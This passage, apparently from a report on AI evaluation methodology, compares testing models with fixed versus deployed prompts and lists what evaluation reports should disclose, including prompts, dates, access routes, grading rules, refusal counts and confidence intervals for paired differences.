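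The argument for testing with deployed prompts is that the results are more relevant, because a product's instructions can change how the model behaves. The International Network's guide recommends that tests match conditions of use as far as practical. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show external validity, meaning that their results hold in real-world conditions.

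Results from deployed prompts are harder to repeat or compare because companies often keep the prompts private, can change them without notice, and use a different one for each product.

| Decision | Suitable prompt | Most useful result |
|---|---|---|
| Has a new release improved on the last one? | The same fixed set for both | Mean paired difference |
| Could a model help with a dangerous task? | The strongest prompts found for that model | Best score, with refusals reported separately |
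| Which model should replace the one in an existing product? | The product's current prompt | Mean on a sample of real requests |
| Which model should a new product use? | One tuned separately for each candidate | Best score, confirmed on new items |
| Can software act on the replies unattended? | The deployed prompt, repeated | Share of items that are always right |
| What do a chatbot's users experience? | The product itself, with real conversations | Rates of error, abstention and refusal |

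A tester can also combine the two approaches by running the full benchmark with a fixed prompt and repeating a random subset with the deployed prompt. The paired difference on the subset estimates how much the deployed prompt would change the benchmark score. This estimate applies only to that product, model and date, and it leaves out the effects of real users and their questions.

### What a report should state

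Unpublished prompts have long made scores hard to interpret. Mizrahi and colleagues noted that the original reports on LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini did not disclose the instruction templates used in their evaluations. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends publishing at least the exact template, the generation settings, the item order, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their scores. It adds that most evidence on format sensitivity comes from capability tests, so safety researchers should check reasonable variations before assuming their scores are stable.

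*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks testers to state the purpose of the evaluation, the kind of use it represents, the model version and settings, and any conflicts of interest. If a model grades the replies, the guide also asks them to give the grader's version and prompt and explain how far humans checked its grades. ISED warns that an automatic grader can consistently overcount or undercount refusals.

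Readers who want to know whether a score applies to a product need five details in particular.

| Detail | What to publish | Why it matters for deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | One complete example exactly as sent, with the system prompt, chat markup, solved examples, options and any supplied start to the reply | Users may have ways to get a caveat or a question back that the test ruled out |
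| Date | The day of the run and any date inserted into the prompt | Products change, and most harnesses don't fix the inserted date |
| Access route | The app or developer interface, exact model version, tools, safeguards and fallback models | The same model can behave differently through another route |
| Extraction rule | The search patterns or grading prompt, the treatment of unreadable replies, and agreement with human readers | A low score may reflect missed answers |
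| Refusal counts | Separate totals for right, wrong, abstained, refused and unreadable replies in each condition | Readers can apply the scoring rule that fits their product |

ISED also recommends confidence intervals. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. It warns that two models with overlapping intervals may not really differ. But when both conditions use the same questions, their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is real. Model Q's intervals, about 66–79% with options and 63–76% without, mostly overlap, although the paired test detected an effect. A report on a format gap should therefore give the interval for the paired difference and the number of items that changed in each direction.

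ISED advises testers to withhold questions that could help someone cause serious harm, and to keep some test items private so that developers can't train on them. Testers can still publish the surrounding instructions with a harmless sample question in place of the real one. If a company won't release its product's system prompt, testers can at least record that one was present, the date, and how they accessed the product.
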